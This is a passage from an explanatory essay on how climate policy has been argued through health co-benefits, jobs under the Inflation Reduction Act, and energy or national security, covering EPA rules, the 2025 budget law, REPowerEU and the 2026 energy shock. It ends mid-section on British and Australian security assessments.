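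That history suggests a drawback of relying on a large co-benefit. In 2011, the benefit from reducing particles was far more than enough to justify the rule, so the agency had little need for a better estimate of the harm from mercury. Once officials set the particle benefit aside, they treated the partial estimate of mercury's harm as if it were complete.

The 2020 decision left the emission limits themselves in force. In 2018, trade groups for electricity companies had asked EPA to keep them because their members had already bought the equipment. Health arguments helped get the rule adopted, but some of its later support came from companies that had opposed the expense and no longer had anything to gain from repeal.

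### The Clean Power Plan as a health measure

The Obama administration used health more openly to promote the Clean Power Plan, its 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. When EPA proposed the rule in 2014, Obama recorded his weekly address at a children's hospital in Washington and talked about asthma. The agency said the final plan would prevent up to 3,600 early deaths and 90,000 asthma attacks in children in 2030. These gains would come from reducing soot and smog by burning less coal, since carbon dioxide at outdoor levels doesn't cause asthma.

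For 2030, EPA estimated climate benefits of $20 billion, health benefits of $14 billion to $34 billion and costs of $8.4 billion. The climate benefits alone exceeded the costs by about $11.6 billion, so the plan, unlike the mercury rule, passed a cost-benefit test on its main purpose. The health benefits alone also exceeded the costs, by $5.6 billion to $25.6 billion. This was a clear case of an added frame, since the administration kept the climate argument and gave it a separate dollar value.

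The $20 billion climate benefit included avoided damage in other countries. When the Trump administration moved to repeal the plan in 2017, it counted only damage within the United States, which reduced the value of preventing a ton of carbon dioxide in 2030 from about $50 to less than $10. At that value, the plan's climate benefit falls below $4 billion, less than half the cost, so whether the plan is worth its cost depends on the health benefits. The 2017 analysts also calculated versions that gave no value to cleaner air in places that already met the national particle standard. An administration could therefore lower the estimates of both benefits by changing assumptions, without disputing that the planet was warming or that soot kills people.

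The health argument did not save the plan. More than two dozen states sued, and the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before it took effect. EPA repealed it in 2019, and in 2022 the court ruled that the agency had lacked the authority to make the power industry shift from coal to cleaner sources in this way. Opponents had argued mainly that the plan went beyond what Congress had allowed EPA to do, and estimates of asthma attacks could not rebut that argument.

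### Should a rule get credit for its side effects?

The economic case for counting co-benefits is that a person who avoids a fatal heart attack is just as well off whichever pollutant the rule was meant to control. In its 2003 guidance on cost–benefit analysis, the White House accordingly told agencies to look for important side benefits and side risks. Regulators also count unwanted side effects and indirect costs, so leaving out indirect benefits would bias the analysis against regulation.

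Critics reply that Congress wrote separate programmes for separate pollutants. EPA sets national standards for fine particles under a part of the Clean Air Act with its own procedures. If reducing particles can justify a rule on almost any chimney emission, the agency can cut particles without following those procedures. This is a serious argument about legal authority, but it gives no reason to doubt that the deaths are real. An agency could publish the full benefits and still decide that the law doesn't let it rely on some of them.

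A more practical objection is that a mercury rule may be an expensive way to reduce particles. If nearly all the benefit comes from removing sulphur dioxide, officials should ask what a rule on sulphur dioxide would cost. But analysts can only compare the two rules if they include the value of reducing particles in both analyses.

Double counting is a danger when rules overlap. If two rules would each require a power plant to install the same scrubber, which saves 10 lives a year, and the analysts for each rule claim those 10 lives, the government will report 20. Analysts can avoid this by measuring each rule against a baseline that includes the rules already in force, so that the second rule gets credit only for what it adds. EPA's 2011 baseline included an earlier rule on pollution that drifts across state borders. Baselines are still open to dispute, because companies may ignore a rule,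 courts may strike it down, and states may have planned to act anyway. The IPCC's estimates have the same weakness when they depend on guesses about how fast countries will clean up their air without a climate policy.

### The 2026 decision on valuing health

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The change first appeared in a rule on the gas turbines that many power plants use. EPA (2026) argued in the rule's economic analysis that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep counting tons of emissions, but would not convert them into dollars until it had enough confidence in its models.

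Some of EPA's reasons have merit. It criticised the "benefit-per-ton" shortcut, in which analysts multiply the tons of pollution prevented by a national average value per ton, although a ton released beside a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It also said health effects are harder to measure as the air gets cleaner. It wants to study whether to treat gains in places that already meet the national standards separately from gains elsewhere. But those standards are set at the level an administrator judged acceptable, and EPA's earlier scientific reviews had found no level below which fine particles are clearly harmless.

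EPA also complained that it used to publish single estimates instead of ranges. But for the mercury rule it published a range, from $37 billion to $90 billion. Uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range. If EPA gives no figure at all, anyone adding up the dollar figures will treat the missing value as zero.

In the turbine analysis, for example, EPA put the rule's net savings to industry at between $33.8 million and $87.0 million, with future amounts discounted at 3 percent a year. Most of the savings came from looser limits for some large, efficient turbines, which burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides, gases that help to form ozone and particles. Summed to 2032, the agency's yearly figures put total nitrogen oxide emissions anywhere from 765 tons lower to 220 tons higher than without the rule. The rule could therefore improve or harm health, while the savings look definite.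 These quantities are small, and the health value would probably have been small too. EPA had put the health benefits of a stricter version proposed in 2024 at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

The change matters more for larger rules. The new language would apply to every proposal from the EPA's air office, including the planned repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, according to an internal email quoted in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026). Analyses under the new language would omit figures like the Clean Power Plan's $14 billion to $34 billion in health benefits.

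An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to monetise health effects does not mean failing to consider or value them. The agency's turbine analysis still describes asthma, heart disease and early death. Economists at Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, object in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that declining to monetise these effects leaves only the industry's costs in dollars and discards peer-reviewed methods the agency had used for decades. The courts may not force a change. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in an interview summarised by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that EPA has to consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how.

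Applying the four checks shows that EPA still names the health risk from particles in its documents and says it is working on better methods. But it no longer reports the risk in a form that people can compare with costs, which makes it easier to give the risk little weight in a decision.

### The end of the endangerment finding

A month later, EPA repealed its 2009 finding that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for much of American climate regulation. Under the Clean Air Act, this "endangerment finding" required EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles, and the agency made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas. The finding's health argument was about the dangers of warming itself, such as heatwaves, rather than the side benefits of burning less coal. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

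EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) confirms that on 12 February 2026 the agency withdrew the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Manufacturers no longer have to measure or report these emissions. The agency said the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion and would not affect its rules on traditional air pollutants.

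When EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it argued partly that climate science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five outside scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. In September 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the support for it had since grown stronger. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court later ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership in running the group that wrote the report.

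EPA left the scientific argument out of the final rule. It wrote in the official summary that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and that such standards would have no material effect on the dangers identified in 2009 anyway. President Trump said the repeal "has nothing to do with public health" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump repeals EPA’s ability to regulate climate pollution*). Experts had assessed the original risk and published their findings, but the government decided that the law gave those findings no role in the decision.

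The health argument did give climate policy allies that would otherwise have no obvious reason to defend it. The American Public Health Association and the American Lung Association were among 17 organisations that sued on 18 February, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. A coalition including 24 states also sued in March.

By early October 2026, the appeals court in Washington had not ruled on whether the repeal is lawful. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a mid-August post on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of climate policy, complained that the judges had not yet set a timetable for the main written arguments. On 5 October, a panel refused a request by young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while their case continues, so it remains in force (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). If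 the courts accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, a later administration could not use the Act to restore the vehicle standards, however large the health benefits, unless Congress changed the law.

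## Jobs and the Inflation Reduction Act

The health benefits behind EPA's rules were estimates, and a new administration could drop them by changing its analysis. With the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) of August 2022, Democrats in Congress tied climate policy to factories and factory wages, which are more tangible than estimates. The IRA was the largest climate law in American history, and it mainly offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make their parts. No Republican voted for it. Its backers hoped that the new jobs would win enough local support, in Republican districts too, to protect the law from repeal. Republicans had a chance to repeal it in 2025, when they controlled the White House and both houses of Congress.

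### From tax credits to local defenders

Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy creates the supporters who later defend it. The credits make it profitable to build a battery factory or a solar farm, and they give car buyers a reason to choose models that use the batteries. Companies then pick sites, hire people and pay local taxes. Workers, suppliers and town officials come to depend on the projects, and their representatives in Congress, whatever their party, have a reason to vote against repeal.

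In the two years before the IRA, companies invested about $9 billion a year in factories for products such as solar panels, batteries and electric cars. From its passage to March 2025, they invested nearly $42 billion a year, according to Rhodium Group's *What Passage of the “One Big Beautiful Bill” Means for US Energy*.

The research firm Rhodium and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) track this spending in a dataset called the Clean Investment Monitor. It shows that companies spent $289 billion on clean energy factories, power projects and industrial plants between July 2022 and December 2024. In *Clean Investment Monitor*, Bermel, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that $223 billion of this, or 77 percent, went to districts that Republicans represented in the new Congress. Companies had yet to spend another $524 billion on announced projects, 77 percent of it also in Republican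 districts.

The IRA did not cause all of this investment. Wind and solar power were already growing, and some projects also had help from states or the 2021 infrastructure law. But a Republican who voted for repeal would often put local projects at risk.

### Whom voters credited

Voters can reward politicians for a new factory only if they notice it and know who helped bring it there. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) tested both conditions with a 2024 survey of 5,026 American adults, measuring how far each lived from new wind and solar projects and from clean energy factories already in operation. Among people in the same state, those in the nearest fifth were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than those in the farthest fifth. But they were no more likely to hold President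 Biden responsible for clean energy investment. The survey could have missed a small effect, but its results rule out one larger than about 7 points.

Overall, 41 percent of people said Biden was responsible, 8 points fewer than said their governor was. The question's wording, "your state", may have favoured governors. But governors had also tried harder to claim credit. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects and found that governors commented on them more often than the White House did. Republican governors never credited Biden, and companies usually thanked governors and local officials. Even Biden and his officials mentioned the infrastructure law, which had some Republican support, more often than the IRA.

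Half of the Republicans surveyed thought clean energy projects were good for the economy, so the jobs argument had some appeal, but people didn't connect the jobs to the law. Gazmararian and colleagues think policy feedback is more likely to work through businesses, which know which credits they claim and can lobby to keep them.

### The letters and the votes

In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal, based partly on the money going to their districts. In March, 21 House Republicans publicly defended the Act's tax credits, up from 18 the previous summer, according to Utility Dive. Their letter (House Republicans, 2025) began with affordable energy and "energy dominance", then turned to national security and jobs. They asked for "targeted and pragmatic" changes. According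 to *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales, 2025), they also warned that they might oppose the budget bill if the credits were repealed. In April, Republican senators cautioned their leader against "full-scale repeal" in a letter published by Sen. Murkowski's office (2025).

Most of the defenders did not represent the districts with the most investment. *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (Rep. Kiggans's office, 2025) names 14 House Republicans who responded together to the first draft of the cuts in May. Only two of them, from Nevada and California, represented one of the 20 districts that received the most money in Bermel and colleagues' data. Many of the 14 held closely contested seats, which may have mattered more than the factories.

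After the House passed its version, 13 House Republicans urged the Senate to improve the credits "substantially and strategically", according to E&E News' *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*. The Senate softened some provisions and passed the bill on 1 July 2025. Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie, according to Rhodium Group's *Senate Reconciliation Bill Keeps Cuts to Clean Energy*, so one more Republican no vote would have defeated the bill. Two days later, the House approved the Senate's text by 218 votes to 214. If two more Republicans had voted no, the House would have tied and the bill would have failed. Of the 13 who wrote to the Senate, only Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania voted no.

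Buddy Carter of Georgia also voted yes, although his district had received $7.9 billion, the second-largest amount in the country. When reporters asked him in March how far he would go to defend the credits, he had said, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

These votes were on a huge budget bill that also extended the 2017 tax cuts and changed health insurance and immigration policy. The local investment was not enough to make Republicans vote against their party's main bill, but they may still have valued the credits, and a vote on the credits alone might have gone differently.

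### What the 2025 law ended and kept

The budget law that Republicans named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act treated the credits very differently from one another and cancelled most of the IRA's grant and loan programmes.

| Credit | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 |
| Electric cars and home efficiency | Ended within about a year |
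| Clean hydrogen | Ends after 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and storage projects | Full credit into the early 2030s, then phased out |
| Existing nuclear plants and carbon capture | Kept |
| Factories making clean energy products | Largely kept, with limits on foreign suppliers and owners |

Most of the surviving credits had support for reasons other than climate change. Nuclear and geothermal plants can run around the clock, and factories provide jobs and reduce dependence on China. Carbon capture appeals to oil and gas companies. A study cited in Inside Climate News' *Some Republicans Defend Clean Energy Tax Credits from Trump Administration Cuts* estimated that the carbon capture credit could cost taxpayers $800 billion over 18 years, with much of the benefit going to the fossil fuel industry.

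Jobs alone can't explain the pattern, though. The electric vehicle supply chain, including batteries, accounted for 93 percent of clean manufacturing investment in the last quarter of 2024, yet Congress ended the credit for people who buy electric cars while keeping the subsidy for making batteries. Rhodium warned that even factories already in operation might cut production or stand idle as a result.

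Party loyalty probably mattered, since Trump had attacked the credits as the "Green New Scam". Money probably mattered too, because Republicans needed savings to help pay for their tax cuts. Ending a widely used credit for solar farms or electric cars saves more than ending one for reactors that are not yet built.

### Whether the surviving credits cut the most emissions

*Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026) compares the American power sector under current policy with its expected path under the IRA and Biden-era EPA rules. In both scenarios, wind, solar and storage provide all the new clean capacity through 2035. New nuclear and geothermal plants can still get credits, but the model adds almost none because their assumed costs are too high. Batteries also keep their credit, but companies install 17 percent fewer because there is less solar power to store. Onshore wind has the largest shortfall,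 with 47 percent of the expected new capacity still built, compared with 80 percent for large solar farms.

The model may underestimate nuclear and geothermal power. Bermel notes that large technology companies have signed contracts supporting more than 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, though much of it will come online after 2035. Rhodium expects the surviving credits to add 2 to 3 gigawatts of geothermal power and at most 5 gigawatts of nuclear by 2035. By comparison, the United States added 31 gigawatts of large-scale solar in 2024, although a gigawatt of nuclear capacity generates much more electricity in a year than a gigawatt of solar.

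Bermel estimates that 74 percent of the new clean capacity and 67 percent of the power sector's emission cuts survive. These are averages for 2025 to 2035, measured from 2021, so they include growth that came before the 2025 law. Less survives by 2035, when the clean fleet reaches about 2.4 times its original size instead of 3.3 times, preserving about 61 percent of the growth (1.4 ÷ 2.3). Power sector emissions are 28 percent higher than on the earlier path in 2030 and 119 percent higher in 2035. Bermel attributes much of the increase to the loss of EPA rules that would have closed coal plants, rather than to the loss of credits.

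The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) compares three groups' projections of how far emissions across the whole economy would fall below their 2005 level by 2035.

| Research group | Earlier policies | After the 2025 law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 40–44% | 25% | 15–19 points |
| Rhodium Group | 41% | 32% | 9 points |
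| Energy Innovation | 45% | 41% | 4 points |

Rhodium puts the increase at 315 million to 574 million tons of greenhouse gases in 2035. It assumed that the main EPA climate rules would disappear with or without the 2025 budget law, so its estimate isolates the law's effect. Princeton's larger gap may partly reflect the loss of those rules. *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Bistline, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of several models, found that the IRA would have roughly doubled emission cuts by 2035, and that the 2025 law moves the country back towards where it would have been without the IRA.

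The credits for wind, solar and electric cars therefore accounted for much of the reduction in emissions, and Congress ended them early. Support for reasons other than climate change is a better predictor of which credits survived than emissions reductions are, though not a perfect one.

### Cancelled and continuing projects

E2 (2026), a business group that supports clean energy, counted 141 projects that companies cancelled, closed or reduced in 2025, with a loss of $57.3 billion in investment, up from 67 projects worth $34.4 billion in 2024. In the first three months of 2026, companies cancelled or reduced another 45, worth $14.3 billion, and announced 66 new ones, worth $19.1 billion. In its review of 2025, E2 put the losses at $19.9 billion in Republican districts and $10.6 billion in Democratic ones.

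The 2025 law was not the only cause of the cancellations. The Roosevelt Institute found that 64 percent of the investment cancelled since July 2025 had lost some or all of its subsidy; the rest had lost none. Carmakers had started scaling back their plans before the law passed, citing weak demand, according to Grist's *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be*. Companies have also found other uses for some cancelled projects. Ford, for example, closed a car battery factory and is refitting it to make batteries that store power for the grid.

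*Clean Investment Monitor* (Tavarez, Hess and colleagues, 2026) reports that total clean investment reached $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the second-highest quarter on record. But 56 percent of that was retail spending, which includes purchases of electric cars, rooftop solar panels and heat pumps. Investment in factories fell from $15 billion at the end of 2024 to $8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest in three years. The factories were supposed to win over Republican districts, but they are struggling even though they kept their tax credits, while solar farms can often make a profit without them.

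### Failure, too little time or partial success

The case that the jobs argument failed rests on two points. Republicans from districts with billions of dollars of investment voted for the cuts less than three years after the IRA passed. And in a poll cited by The New Republic, 47 percent of voters who called themselves pro-climate, and who might have defended the law, had heard little or nothing about it.

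Its defenders can reply that three years was too short. At the end of 2024, companies had yet to spend $524 billion of the $813 billion in the dataset, about 64 percent. In the Virginia district of Jen Kiggans, who led the May statement, 95 percent was still unspent. Factories that haven't been built have few workers who could call their representative. People may also fight harder for a job they have or have lost than for one a company has only promised.

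Some evidence counts against this reply. In Carter's district, companies had already spent 91 percent of the announced money, and he still voted for the law. Gazmararian and colleagues also found that living near a working factory didn't make people more likely to credit Biden. But they surveyed people only two years after the IRA passed, and did not look separately at those who had got jobs at the plants. More time might have helped, but probably only if someone had also told people where the money came from.

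The best argument for partial success is that early Republican proposals would have eliminated the credits entirely. The letter writers got what they had mostly asked for, which was something short of full repeal. Bermel calls the remaining credits a "policy floor" because they have now survived votes led by each party. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the letters, since nuclear power and carbon capture had Republican supporters long before 2022.

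On the evidence so far, the jobs argument seems to have helped save support for factories and a few favoured technologies but did little for wind, solar and electric cars. A representative who cared only about the battery plant in his district could defend the plant's tax credit, vote to end the credit for electric cars, and tell his voters he had stood up for their jobs.

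## Energy security and national security as reasons for climate policy

Governments have used two security arguments for climate policy. The energy security argument is that a country that gets its power from wind and sunlight needs less fuel from abroad. The national security argument is that warming will cause shortages, disasters and conflicts that armed forces have to deal with. Someone who doubts climate science can still accept the energy security argument, but the national security argument only persuades people who believe warming is dangerous.

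### The aims of REPowerEU

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied almost half of the European Union's imported gas. In May, the European Commission's *REPowerEU Plan* (2022) set out how the EU could stop buying Russian gas, oil and coal by saving energy, finding other suppliers and building renewables faster.

The plan built on "Fit for 55", a package of laws that the Commission had proposed a year earlier to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent by 2030. The Commission kept that goal but proposed raising some of the targets for reaching it. Renewables would provide 45 percent of the EU's energy by 2030 instead of 40 percent, which meant 1,236 gigawatts of renewable power capacity instead of 1,067. Solar capacity would more than double by 2025, and households and businesses would install 10 million heat pumps in five years.

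Permits for a wind farm could take up to nine years. To speed up construction, the Commission wanted governments to treat renewable energy as an "overriding public interest" when deciding on permits. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, objected that the plan helped renewables but undermined environmental law, according to a headline listed by IEU Monitoring.

The European Commission's *REPowerEU* (2022), which announced the plan of that name, presented record imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid for shipping, as an achievement alongside its advice on saving energy. The Commission estimated that the plan would need €210 billion of extra investment by 2027. Its infrastructure estimates up to 2030 included €29 billion for the power grid and €10 billion for gas pipelines and import terminals. It also accepted that some coal plants might run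 longer than planned.

The Commission added energy security to the climate case, speaking of a "double urgency" to end dependence on Russia and tackle the climate crisis, as Balkan Green Energy News reported. It could also point to a poll in which 84 percent of people agreed that the war made investment in renewables more urgent. The poll question can't show whether the war changed anyone's mind, and the six-country experiment described earlier found that an energy security argument won no more support on average than a climate one.

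### What the EU built

EU governments and the European Parliament agreed a binding renewables target of 42.5 percent in 2023, with 45 percent as an aspiration. EU solar capacity roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Germany opened its first LNG terminal in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the end of 2024, new and enlarged terminals had added about 70 billion cubic metres a year to the EU's import capacity.

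Power companies burned more coal in 2022, as the Commission had expected, partly because drought reduced hydropower and French nuclear plants were under repair. Coal power then fell by about a quarter in 2023, and in 2024 the EU got more electricity from solar than from coal. Gas demand was about a fifth lower in 2023 than in 2021. Renewables explain only part of that drop. Mild winters also reduced demand, and high prices made some factories cut production.

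The return to coal was therefore brief, but the gas terminals remain, and many have run well below capacity because demand fell. The Commission had promised that its limited additions would not lock the EU into fossil fuels. Idle terminals cause no emissions themselves, but their owners have a reason to look for customers.

### A wind farm and a gas terminal compared

The Commission's plan mentions a floating LNG terminal near Alexandroupolis in northern Greece, with a budget of about €364 million and a capacity of up to 5.5 billion cubic metres of gas a year. If the terminal ran at full capacity and all its gas replaced Russian gas in power stations, how much offshore wind power would it take to replace the same amount?

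A billion cubic metres of gas contains roughly 10 terawatt-hours of energy, and a gas power station turns about half of that into electricity:

electricity to replace = 5.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 27.5 terawatt-hours a year

One gigawatt of offshore wind that averages 40 percent of its maximum output generates about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.40). Replacing the gas would take about 8 gigawatts (27.5 ÷ 3.5), or several large wind farms. Burning a billion cubic metres of gas releases about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the figure used to calculate the emissions below.

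| Per year | Gas terminal | 8 gigawatts of offshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Russian gas avoided | 5.5 billion cubic metres | 5.5 billion cubic metres |
| Total gas imports avoided | None | 5.5 billion cubic metres |
| Carbon dioxide from burning gas | 11 million tonnes | None |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | None | 11 million tonnes |

A minister who only wants to stop buying from Russia would rate the two options equally on the first row and then choose the terminal, because it is quicker and far cheaper to build. At an assumed €3 billion per gigawatt, the wind farms would cost €24 billion. But the terminal's users also have to buy gas, and 55 terawatt-hours a year would cost them €1.65 billion at an assumed €30 per megawatt-hour.

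A minister who wants to reduce dependence on all foreign suppliers has a stronger reason to choose wind, even without caring about the climate. The comparison somewhat favors wind because it leaves out the cost of backup for calm days and the fact that a wind farm can't heat a house that still has a gas boiler. It also favors LNG in some ways by omitting methane leaks and the energy used to cool and ship the gas.

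### The American energy emergency

Donald Trump used energy security to promote fossil fuels. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he declared a national energy emergency. He cited hostile foreign powers, high prices and the need for a reliable domestic supply (Federal Register, 2025), which resemble the EU's reasons for climate policy. He told agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, partly through faster reviews under laws that protect water and endangered species.

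The order defines "energy" as crude oil, natural gas, liquids from oil and gas production, refined petroleum products, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals. *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), by the law firm Van Ness Feldman, notes that the order leaves out wind and sunlight. The definition does cover several low-carbon sources, including nuclear and geothermal power, which kept their tax credits in the 2025 budget law.

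The administration objected that wind and solar are intermittent. Grid operators do need power on still evenings, but they can get it from batteries or other plants, and solar panels reduce the amount of fuel a country needs even though they work only by day. No foreign government can cut off the wind, so the order's concern about hostile suppliers would normally favour turbines, though their parts may come from abroad.

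On 11 February 2026, the day before EPA withdrew the endangerment finding, Trump called coal essential to national and economic security and told the military to seek long-term contracts for coal power (*Executive Order 14386*, Federal Register, 2026). He said this would keep bases running during disasters and wars, and he cited the 2025 emergency. *Trump Will Order Defense Department to Buy Coal Power* (McKenna, 2026) reports that climate and security experts called the plan outdated and said it could put the United States at a competitive disadvantage.

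The military argument has some basis, because a coal plant with a large pile of fuel beside it can keep running when a gas pipeline fails. But the order includes no test of whether coal is the best way to protect a particular base, and it doesn't mention emissions. If the military signs long contracts for security reasons, those contracts could keep coal plants open after cheaper backup power becomes available.

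### The energy shock of 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave governments a new reason to worry about imported fuel. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG). European countries that had replaced Russian gas with LNG were still exposed, because Qatar ships its LNG through the strait and a shortage raises the price of LNG from other suppliers.

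In *Iran war analysis*, Gabbatiss (2026) counted 185 measures and announcements by 60 governments after about a month. Most governments first tried to protect people from high prices, and at least 28 countries cut fuel taxes. Others tried to reduce demand by restricting driving or making public transport cheaper. By August, more than 115 countries had taken some kind of action, an International Energy Agency (IEA) official said in a webinar (Winston, 2026).

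At least eight countries planned to burn more coal or reconsidered their plans to phase it out: Japan, South Korea, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Thailand, Pakistan, Germany and Italy. They mostly kept old plants open or ran them harder rather than building new ones. Leaders in India, Barbados and the United Kingdom stressed the need for clean power. The governments of France and the Philippines linked new renewable projects to the crisis, so the Philippines was using the same shortage as a reason for both coal and renewables.

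Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said countries were turning to domestic energy sources ranging from renewables and nuclear power to coal, oil and gas (quoted in Gas Outlook, 2026). MarineLink's *Iran War Exposes Risks of Fossil Fuel Dependence* (2026) reports that after the 2022 shock, too, some governments sped up wind and solar projects, while many increased domestic gas and coal production.

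Spain offers some evidence that renewables protect a country from such shocks. It has added more than 40 gigawatts of wind and solar since 2019, and gas plants now set its wholesale electricity price in about 15 percent of hours, compared with 90 percent in Italy. *The largest energy crisis in modern history is only beginning*, a 2026 Semafor opinion article, gives these figures and a forecast Spanish price of about €66 per megawatt-hour for the rest of 2026, a little over half the Italian one. But this compares only two countries, and wind and solar power did not help Spaniards with petrol cars. The Spanish government still announced €5 billion in aid.

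The crisis also made some buyers doubt gas. New Zealand's plan for an LNG terminal became uncertain, and Gabbatiss cites a Reuters report that the Vietnamese company Vingroup wanted to drop an LNG power plant in favour of renewables. In 2022, Europeans had treated LNG as the secure alternative to Russian pipeline gas, so whether buyers saw LNG as secure depended on which supplier had most recently failed.

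The IEA expected the world to invest $2.2 trillion in renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification in 2026, and $1.2 trillion in fossil fuels. Most of that money would follow decisions made before the war, so these totals are a poor measure of how governments responded to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Hormuz and the Energy Transition* (2026) argues that a price shock alone will not cause a shift to clean energy and that governments have to bring it about.

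### Retired officers and the "threat multiplier"

The military argument for climate policy became prominent in the United States through retired military officers rather than environmental campaigners. In 2006, CNA, a research organisation that the Defense Department helps to fund, brought together 11 retired admirals and generals. They published their conclusions in April 2007, according to the LSU Law Center's *Climate Change Threats to National Security*.

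The officers looked 30 to 40 years ahead because new military equipment takes that long to develop. According to CNA's *National Security and Climate Change*, they wanted to add "a new voice and perspective" to the debate. Their best-known conclusion was that climate change is a "threat multiplier" in unstable regions. For example, a drought might ruin farmers in a country with a weak government. Some of them then move to a crowded city, food prices rise, and an armed group recruits people who have no work. The drought worsens an existing danger but is not the only cause of the fighting.

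This claim is more careful than saying that warming causes wars, but it is harder to test, because an analyst would have to estimate how much of the violence would have happened in a wetter year. The officers also expected warming to increase tensions in stable regions and treated energy dependence as a related problem, according to Sustainable Security's *National Security And The Threat of Climate Change*. The Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007) reports their recommendation that military planners account for the effects of climate change.

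Such planning can help the armed forces cope with warming without doing much to slow it. For example, a navy can raise its piers to prepare for higher seas while its ships continue to burn oil.

### Climate in US intelligence assessments

The Director of National Intelligence sends Congress an Annual Threat Assessment, a public summary of what the spy agencies consider the main dangers to the country. For more than a decade it included climate change, even during Trump's first term. The 2019 edition warned that worsening heatwaves, droughts and floods, along with rising seas, threatened health, infrastructure, water and food. That year the White House also planned a panel to challenge such findings. William Happer, a physicist on the National Security Council staff who rejects mainstream climate science, was to lead it, but the plan failed.

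In March 2025, the US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment omitted climate change for the first time in over a decade, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Erin Sikorsky of the Center for Climate and Security, an American research institute, noted in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate* (2025) that even a text box about Russia and the Arctic left out the melting ice. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators that awareness of the environment was "a given" and that she had focused on the most critical threats, as Julia Musto reported in The Independent.

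The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) covers mainly the next year and arranges threats "by actor or perpetrator". Drug gangs and terrorists come first, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A drought has no perpetrator, so it fits poorly in this format and in Ole Wæver's account of security as one will trying to override another. But the format can't fully explain why the assessment omits climate change. The assessment could have mentioned the loss of sea ice when discussing Russia's plans for the Arctic, without treating the ice as an actor.

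The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment again left out climate change. It mentions extreme weather once, as an indirect cause of migration from poor countries, and describes the Arctic as more "accessible" without explaining why. In *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, Sikorsky (2026) also reports that in 2025 Gabbard gutted the climate and environment office at the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range analysis. She said the office had been pushing a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities.

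On the four checks, the intelligence agencies stopped naming and assessing climate risk in their main public report and lost much of the office that studied it. They may still produce classified work on climate, but outsiders can't tell whether officials use it. Climate had stayed in these reports for years under presidents of both parties because it was framed as a security issue, but that framing didn't prevent these changes once a director decided it wasn't one.

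### British and Australian assessments

In January 2026, the UK government published *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, a security assessment of damage to the natural world, which warming makes worse. Its first key judgement is that the decline and collapse of ecosystems threaten British security and prosperity. The government says that crop failures, worse natural disasters and outbreaks of disease are already happening, and it rates its confidence in each judgement. It also warns that within two decades many critical ecosystems could pass tipping points, beyond which the damage is hard to stop.

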